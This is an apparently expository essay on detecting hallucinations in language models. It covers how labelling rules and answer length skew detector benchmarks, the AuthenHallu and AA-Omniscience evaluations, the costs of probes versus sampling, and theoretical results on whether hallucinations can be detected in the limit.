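Three people checked 200 of Mistral-7B's answers to Natural Questions. Only 40% of the answers that the overlap rule had labelled hallucinated were wrong, compared with 74% of those that GPT-4o-mini had labelled wrong. The sample exaggerates the rule's faults because it was chosen to include many answers on which the two labels disagreed. But the choice of label also changed the results of whole experiments. The table gives average AUROC over Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD. EigenScore measures how much the hidden states of several sampled answers differ.

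| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B, overlap | Llama-3.1-8B, judge | Mistral-7B, overlap | Mistral-7B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |

EigenScore ranks first for both models with overlap labels, but semantic entropy ranks first with the judge's labels. The largest drop was in perplexity's score for Mistral on Natural Questions, from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides the difference by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%. The size of the drop depends on how a model words its answers, as the two more stable results for Llama illustrate. Including five worked examples in the prompt, which encourages short replies, usually reduced the gap.

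Answer length explains much of the inflation. EigenScore correlated with length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. The researchers also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which lengthened them without adding claims. After four repetitions, AUROC on Natural Questions with overlap labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964. Long answers fail the overlap rule, so a detector that responds to length matches the labels even if it cannot recognise errors.

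Answer length also helps detect errors in these datasets. With the judge's labels and worked examples in the prompt, a detector that used only the length of a single answer scored 0.671 for Llama and 0.693 for Mistral. It beat perplexity for Mistral (0.635) but not for Llama (0.784), and semantic entropy beat it for both (0.773 for Llama and 0.732 for Mistral). Wrong answers tended to be longer, perhaps because a model that starts with a mistake goes on to elaborate on it. HaluEval's false answers are longer too, so a detector can use length as a shortcut even when it sees one answer at a time.

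A rule based on length would be of little use to someone who asks for a long report. It would also penalise an answer for including more true claims, which hurts anyone looking for the details a shorter output omits. The judge's labels do not measure falsehood alone either, because the study counts a refusal to answer as a hallucination.

### Answers from real conversations

Most test questions come from quizzes, searches or encyclopaedias, but people ask chatbots for other things. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) built a benchmark called AuthenHallu from conversations that users had with 25 models between April and August 2023. They started with a million conversations and kept those in English that had exactly two exchanges and no harmful content. They used a program to group these by subject and took the conversations closest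 to the centre of each group, leaving out stories and computer code. The benchmark contains 400 conversations with 800 answers.

Three people independently labelled the first 200 conversations. They agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.59, and a lead annotator settled disagreements. When Ren and colleagues scored one annotator's labels against another's, as if the first annotator were a detector, the average F1 was 0.74. One person labelled the other 200 conversations.

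The annotators found hallucinations in 251 answers, or 31%. Of these, 157 conflicted with facts, 85 with the user's request and 9 with something else in the conversation. Calling the second group hallucinations stretches the term, because an answer can fail to address the request without saying anything false. In one example, a user asks how to make amphetamines and the model describes what amphetamines are. This group makes up a third of the positive labels, and a detector that checks facts would reasonably miss many of them.

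Ren and colleagues then gave each question and answer to six open models and asked whether the answer contained a hallucination. The models had no search engine, source documents or worked examples.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
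| Gemma-3-27B | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Best majority vote of three | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

Flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.48, and four of the judges scored either slightly above that or below it. The best judge's score looks better when compared with the annotators' 0.74, which is roughly the highest a detector could be expected to score on such labels. Combining judges did not help. Ren and colleagues attribute this to shared errors, but each combination also gave weaker judges' votes the same weight as the strongest judge's. Showing the judge the earlier exchange raised Qwen3-32B's F1 by 0.004 and lowered F1 for the other five.

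As a judge, Qwen3-32B flagged about 256 answers, of which 162 contained a hallucination, and missed 89 other answers that contained one. It wrongly flagged 17% of the good answers. If a newer model made errors in only 5% of its answers and the judge performed equally well on them, one flag in six would be right. The judge might do worse, because a better model's remaining errors are probably harder to notice.

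AuthenHallu tests judges on realistic requests, but it has only one answer per request. The conversations took place years ago, often with models that few people still run, so researchers cannot easily sample more answers from those models or read their hidden states. The datasets closest to real use are therefore the least suited to comparing one-output detectors with detectors that need several.

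### How often current models guess

Current models know far more than those of 2023, but they still differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests language models, introduced a benchmark for this in November 2025 that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is the current version, released in October 2026 without the questions that had become too easy. It has 3,000 questions about business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. The hallucination rate is

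wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals).

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, not among all the answers it gave. Two Google models have the lowest rate, 4%: Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%, so a low rate does not require much knowledge.

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so about 12% of its responses must be wrong and the remaining 9% partial or refused. That implies a hallucination rate of about 57%, meaning that when the model doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time instead of a partial answer or a refusal.

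A low rate is not always better for the reader. Consider two models that each receive 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Refused | Hallucination rate | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 11% |
| Model B | 40 | 6 | 54 | 10% | 13% |

Model B guesses much less often, but a slightly larger share of the answers it gives are wrong. The last column is the relevant one for detection because it shows how common errors are among the answers a user sees.

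Changes between model versions can be large. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by four points. These figures come from the older set of questions, so they aren't directly comparable with figures from the current version. Publishing some of the questions doesn't seem to have distorted scores so far. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average.

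The laboratories' own measurements are harder to assess. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) tracks changes to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra. The announcement first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% for the model, then 2% a few hours later, and 4.2% again by the next day. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI attributed such changes to fixes and said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version and test run, a variation as large as Astra's reported hallucination rate.

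Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the technical document published with the model barely describes the hallucination test and omits the number of items. Without the questions and the number of items, nobody outside the company can tell how OpenAI's 4.2% relates to Artificial Analysis' 51% for the same model. Both figures may be accurate, since a small share of a model's claims can be false even if it guesses at half of the questions it cannot answer correctly.

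### Detectors lag behind the models

These figures describe models rather than detectors. Experiments on detectors have mostly used older or smaller models, and the table lists some of the larger or more recent ones.

| Type of detector | Models in the experiments | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B | Obeso and colleagues; Hussain and Kantarcioglu |
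| Token probabilities | GPT-4o-mini | Villani and colleagues |
| Disagreement between samples or models | GPT-4o | Hamidieh and colleagues |
| Agreement between samples | Claude Opus 4.7 | Ding |
| Filter based on retrieved evidence | GPT-6 Luna | Rehman and Yeh |

Researchers outside AI laboratories can apply detection methods that use only text, with or without sources, to each new model release, but not methods that use hidden states.

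Extrapolating from the open models is risky. In PARALLAX, DRIFT's AUROC on TruthfulQA ranged from 0.59 with a four-billion-parameter Gemma model to 0.81 with Qwen2.5-72B, but model size made no consistent difference on HaluBench. On both benchmarks, the models were processing answers they had not written. Tan and colleagues' results suggest that methods that compare samples may work less well on larger models, because a larger share of those models' errors were consistent across samples.

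Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, Artificial Analysis' version of a legal benchmark, tests new models by comparing every document they produce with the source documents for its task. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. The benchmark uses a hallucination detector on demanding tasks, but it measures the models' performance, not how many errors the detector misses.

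### What one pass and ten more outputs cost

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also timed the detectors. With hidden states already available, SAPLMA took 111 milliseconds per item and DRIFT 1.2 seconds. A probe that used only statistics of the token probabilities took 2 milliseconds. SelfCheckGPT needed ten further outputs, which they estimated would take about ten minutes of processor time per prompt for a 70-billion-parameter model.

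These figures exaggerate the difference because the time for the probes leaves out running the model. Hussain and Kantarcioglu add 9.6 milliseconds per prompt for obtaining the hidden states, but one of their tables describes this as the time to load saved states from disk, and it roughly equals 15.6 seconds of loading divided by 1,634 prompts. The probes themselves could be much faster. A logistic regression with 49,164 inputs needs about that many multiplications, which take a modern processor well under a millisecond, so most of DRIFT's 1.2 seconds must be spent preparing the data.

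It is more useful to compare the computation each method adds with the computation needed to generate the answer. A company that runs its own model already computes the hidden states, so a probe adds almost nothing, while ten more outputs require about ten times as much generation. Processing those outputs together saves time. In Qiao and colleagues' test, generating seven outputs this way took less than three times as long as generating one. Running an open model over the finished text takes more computation than a probe alone, but it needs only one pass.

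Probes also need labelled training data, a cost that timings leave out. SAPLMA and DRIFT came close to their best TruthfulQA scores in PARALLAX with 250 labelled examples. At the 50 cents per answer that Rykov and colleagues estimated for human labelling, that is $125. If an answer costs one cent to generate, generating ten more for comparison costs ten cents, so the labels match the cost of sampling after 1,250 answers. This is cheap for a company that handles many requests of one type. But a probe that fails on new tasks needs new labels for each one, and probably for each new model, while a method that compares samples can start without any.

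## What theory says about detection without outside knowledge

Training a probe requires both answers labelled true and answers labelled false. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) offers a theoretical reason by proving that true examples alone are usually not enough to establish whether a model hallucinates. The theorem is narrower than the title suggests, because its detector has to judge everything a model could ever output rather than a single answer.

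### Detection as a problem about sets

The theory starts with a numbered list of all possible statements. The true ones form a set, K. The detector is given a collection of candidate sets that includes K, but K is not identified. It then receives true statements one at a time, in any order, and every statement in K eventually appears. Another set, G, contains everything the model can output. The model hallucinates if G contains any statement outside K.

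After each example, the detector guesses whether the model hallucinates. It can check whether a given statement belongs to G or to any candidate set, but it gets no feedback on its guesses. It succeeds "in the limit" if it makes only finitely many wrong guesses, whichever candidate is K, whatever the order of the examples and whatever the model can output. These rules are generous because the examples contain no errors and the detector has unlimited time, so a failure under them can't be due to bad data or slow computers.

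The theorem applies to countable collections, whose sets can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. For such a collection, a successful detector exists if and only if a learner could identify K from the same examples. E. Mark Gold introduced this identification problem in 1967, and Dana Angluin found the exact condition for solving it in 1980. Her condition is that every set in the collection has a "tell-tale", a finite group of its statements such that no other set in the collection that lies inside it contains the whole group. Most collections of interest fail this condition.

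One direction of the proof is simple. Once a learner has identified K, the detector searches the list of statements for one that is in G but not in K. For the other direction, suppose a detector exists. The learner gives the detector each candidate set as if it were a model's range of outputs. If a candidate lacks some statement in K, that statement eventually appears among the examples. If a candidate contains all of K and more, the detector eventually reports a hallucination. The learner picks the first candidate that has passed both tests so far, and from some point on this is always K.

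### One false statement among infinitely many

Detection can fail for a small family of possible sets of true statements. Either every statement is true or exactly one is false, and the model can output all of them in both cases.

| Candidate for K | True statements | Does the model hallucinate? |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | No |
| All but 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5, … | Yes, with statement 1 |
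| All but 2 | 1, 3, 4, 5, … | Yes, with statement 2 |
| All but 3, and so on | 1, 2, 4, 5, … | Yes, with statement 3 |

Suppose an adversary shows the detector 2, 3, 4, ..., holding back 1. If 1 never appeared, it would be false, so a successful detector must eventually answer "hallucinates". The adversary then shows 1 and holds back the next number that has not yet appeared. The detector must eventually answer "hallucinates" again, and the adversary then shows that number too. If this goes on forever, every number appears, so every statement is true and the model does not hallucinate. Yet the detector has given the wrong answer infinitely often.

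Some other infinite collections can be learned. Suppose the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. A learner can guess the multiples of the examples' greatest common divisor. After 12 and 18 it guesses the multiples of 6, and after 8 it switches to the multiples of 2. The guess is right at the latest when the smallest number in K has appeared. Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly present this collection as an impossible case, but the mistake does not affect their proof. A rule connects the multiples, so a few examples determine the rest. In the table, an example doesn't help the learner work out which of the unseen statements is false.

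### The theorem does not cover a single output

If G contains only one statement, detection in the limit is always possible. The detector can call the statement false until it appears among the examples and true from then on. Because the examples eventually include every true statement and never include a false one, the detector makes only finitely many wrong guesses for any collection. The same method works for any finite G. The impossibility arises only for models with infinitely many possible outputs, so the theorem does not prove that nobody can detect a hallucination in one answer.

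This result has little practical use, because the method labels every new true statement false until someone supplies it as an example. A useful detector has to classify statements it has not seen, and success in the limit does not measure how well it does that. If there had to be a single point after which the detector classified every statement correctly, it would have to identify K, and the difficulty would return.

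### What false examples add

In their second theorem, Karbasi and colleagues give the detector every possible statement, one at a time, with a correct label of true or false. Detection then succeeds for every countable collection. The detector checks whether G contains any statement labelled false so far. If the model hallucinates, one of its false statements eventually appears with its label, and if the model doesn't hallucinate, the detector never raises an alarm. In the one-hole example, the detector needs only one labelled falsehood to decide.

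The proof works because the labels eventually cover every statement, so the detector only has to look statements up. A real probe learns from a few hundred or a few thousand labels and has to generalise to new statements, which the theorem neither guarantees nor rules out. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many false examples a detector needs and what happens if some labels are wrong. They see the result as support for training models with human feedback, but it is stronger support for using false examples in general than for any particular method.

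A weaker kind of evidence is a pair of statements of which exactly one is true, with no indication of which. A claim and its negation form such a pair. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies what a learner can identify from these pairs. If exactly one statement is false, every pair must include it, so the pairs (3, 8) and (3, 5) show that statement 3 is the false one. But suppose K, the set of true statements, is either {a₁, a₂, …} or {b₁, b₂, …}, and these sets share no statements. One true example would show which set is K, whereas the pairs (a₁, b₁), (a₂, b₂) and so on fit both.

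Li and colleagues prove that, with error-free data, pairs never make a collection identifiable if true examples alone do not. When the data may contain errors, pairs can work where true examples fail. Suppose exactly one statement is false. If it may appear among the true examples, a learner can no longer identify it, because the examples might list every statement. The learner can still identify it from pairs, even if any finite number of them are wrong. Two contradictory outputs from a language model are weaker evidence than such a pair, since both may be false, as when one says Marie Curie was born in Kraków and the other says Paris.

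### Writing errors and judging them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) relates how often a model writes errors to how often it misjudges whether statements are valid. The result applies to base models, which have been trained to predict text but not trained further in how to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues divide a finite set of plausible texts into valid ones, V, and errors, E, and assume that the training text contains no errors.

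The judging test consists half of valid texts, drawn as they occur in the training distribution, and half of errors drawn uniformly at random. The model's own probabilities serve as the judge: a text counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The misclassification rate includes both accepted errors and rejected valid texts. The theorem is

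error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts it accepts and their total probability under the training distribution. Training a model to predict text tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

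For a model that answers prompts, |V| and |E| become the largest number of valid answers and the smallest number of wrong ones to any prompt. Take questions about birthdays in a fixed format. Each has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%. Suppose the training text always gives the right date. The inequality then yields the following for three invented models:

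| Model | Misclassified | δ | Lowest possible error rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows half the dates, guesses the rest at random | 25% | 0 | 49.5% | 49.9% |
| Knows half the dates, declines the rest | 25% | 50% | No constraint | 0% |
| Splits its probability between the right date and one wrong date for each person | 0.1% | 0 | No constraint | 50% |

The bound is almost exact for the guessing model. The declining model avoids it by being badly calibrated. It gives half its probability to "I don't know", which never appeared in the training text. Kalai and colleagues therefore describe hallucination as inevitable only for base models. A system that answered only from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and declined everything else, would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, makes the same point.

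The third model matters most for detection. It passes the judging test almost perfectly because the test picks wrong dates at random and rarely includes the one the model favours. Yet half of its answers are wrong, and its probabilities cannot separate them from the right ones. A detector has to identify the errors a model writes, so a low misclassification rate in this theorem does not imply good detection.

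Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already proved a more specific bound for arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what somebody ate for lunch. A calibrated model's hallucination rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of facts in its training text that appear exactly once. This share estimates how many facts are missing from the text. If 200,000 of a million recorded facts appear once, the bound is about 20%, minus small corrections and any miscalibration. The bound gives no reason to expect errors about facts that appear repeatedly, or about arithmetic. Invented book and article titles therefore probably have another cause, since most real titles appear in many places.

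### Avoiding falsehoods and covering the truth

A model can avoid falsehoods by keeping to a small number of safe statements. In the one-hole example, it could always output the number after the largest one it has seen, such as 8 after the examples 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7. Once an example larger than the false statement has appeared, this rule never produces a falsehood, even though no learner can identify K. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) explains that generation only requires staying inside some safe part of the set, while identification requires knowing its whole boundary.

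The rule never goes back to 3 or 6, and at least one of them is true. A model that can output both covers more true statements but may also output a false one. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) prove in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that this conflict is general. They call a model consistent if everything it can output is true and new, and say it has breadth if it can output every true statement absent from its training examples. For any collection that a learner cannot identify, no training method can give a model that writes one token at a time both properties, even in the limit. If one could, a learner could identify K by checking what the model can output. With labelled false examples, both properties are possible for every countable collection.

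The conflict remains even if the model is allowed to miss a finite number of true statements, at least for models whose range of outputs eventually stops changing. But less demanding kinds of coverage are possible. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, cite an algorithm that works for any countable collection of infinite sets. It eventually makes no errors and, over its whole run, outputs at least half of K. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, because it is not allowed to repeat the examples, which may make up the other half. This does not contradict the impossibility of breadth, which concerns everything a model could output at one moment.

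Panigrahi and colleagues also study generators that keep making errors forever, at a limited rate. This requires uncountable collections. For example, they construct a collection on which a generator can achieve an error rate of exactly 10% and coverage of exactly 30%. No generator can achieve a lower error rate on this collection, and none can achieve higher coverage, however many errors it makes.

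A model with a low error rate can also make many different errors. Suppose a model answers 1,000 times, repeating one true statement 990 times and making ten different false ones. Its error rate is 1%, but once duplicates are removed, 10 of its 11 statements are false. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore prove separate results for generators that are not allowed to repeat themselves.

Reducing errors also loses correct answers in experiments, but there the reason is that detectors are imperfect. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the revised version of the 2025 paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice and decline if the answers disagreed. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% of the questions to 14%, and its right answers fell from 49% to 42%. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a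 Way Forward* (2026) gives an example with a larger loss, in which reducing a well-calibrated model's error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding 52% of its valid answers.

### Why one output cannot measure coverage

One false output is enough to show that a model hallucinates, but coverage, the share of correct answers a model can give, depends on its whole range of outputs. Suppose a drug has ten side effects, and a user asks two models to name one. The first model always answers "nausea", while the second gives each of the ten equally often. If both answer "nausea", the user can't tell from those answers that the first model covers only one of the ten side effects and the second covers all of them.

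The answer's probability would not settle the question either. It is 100% for the first model and 10% for the second, but the second model's remaining 90% could just as well belong to false answers. Measuring coverage requires either many outputs or direct access to the model's range, plus a way to tell which claims are true.

### Room for detectors that work

The impossibility theorem requires a detector to succeed on every set in the collection, with every order of examples and every possible model. A detector that stayed wrong about one model in a million would fail this standard, even if it were useful. In subjects where rules connect the facts, true examples may be enough for detection, as they are for the multiples. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying the easier task of detecting only whether the density of hallucinations exceeds a chosen threshold.

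The theorem also assumes that the checker has no reference works to consult, so it does not apply to one that can look up Curie's birthplace in a reliable source.

Other impossibility proofs have a similar scope. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* cites work by Banerjee and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, who use the halting problem to conclude that no computable model can verify every truth. The halting problem is that no program can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. A detector for medical summaries does not have to decide this, and it can pass a claim it cannot judge to a person.

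The same caution applies to the positive theorems. Success in the limit puts no bound on how long a detector takes to stop making errors, so a detector could satisfy the definition and still be wrong for longer than anyone would use it.
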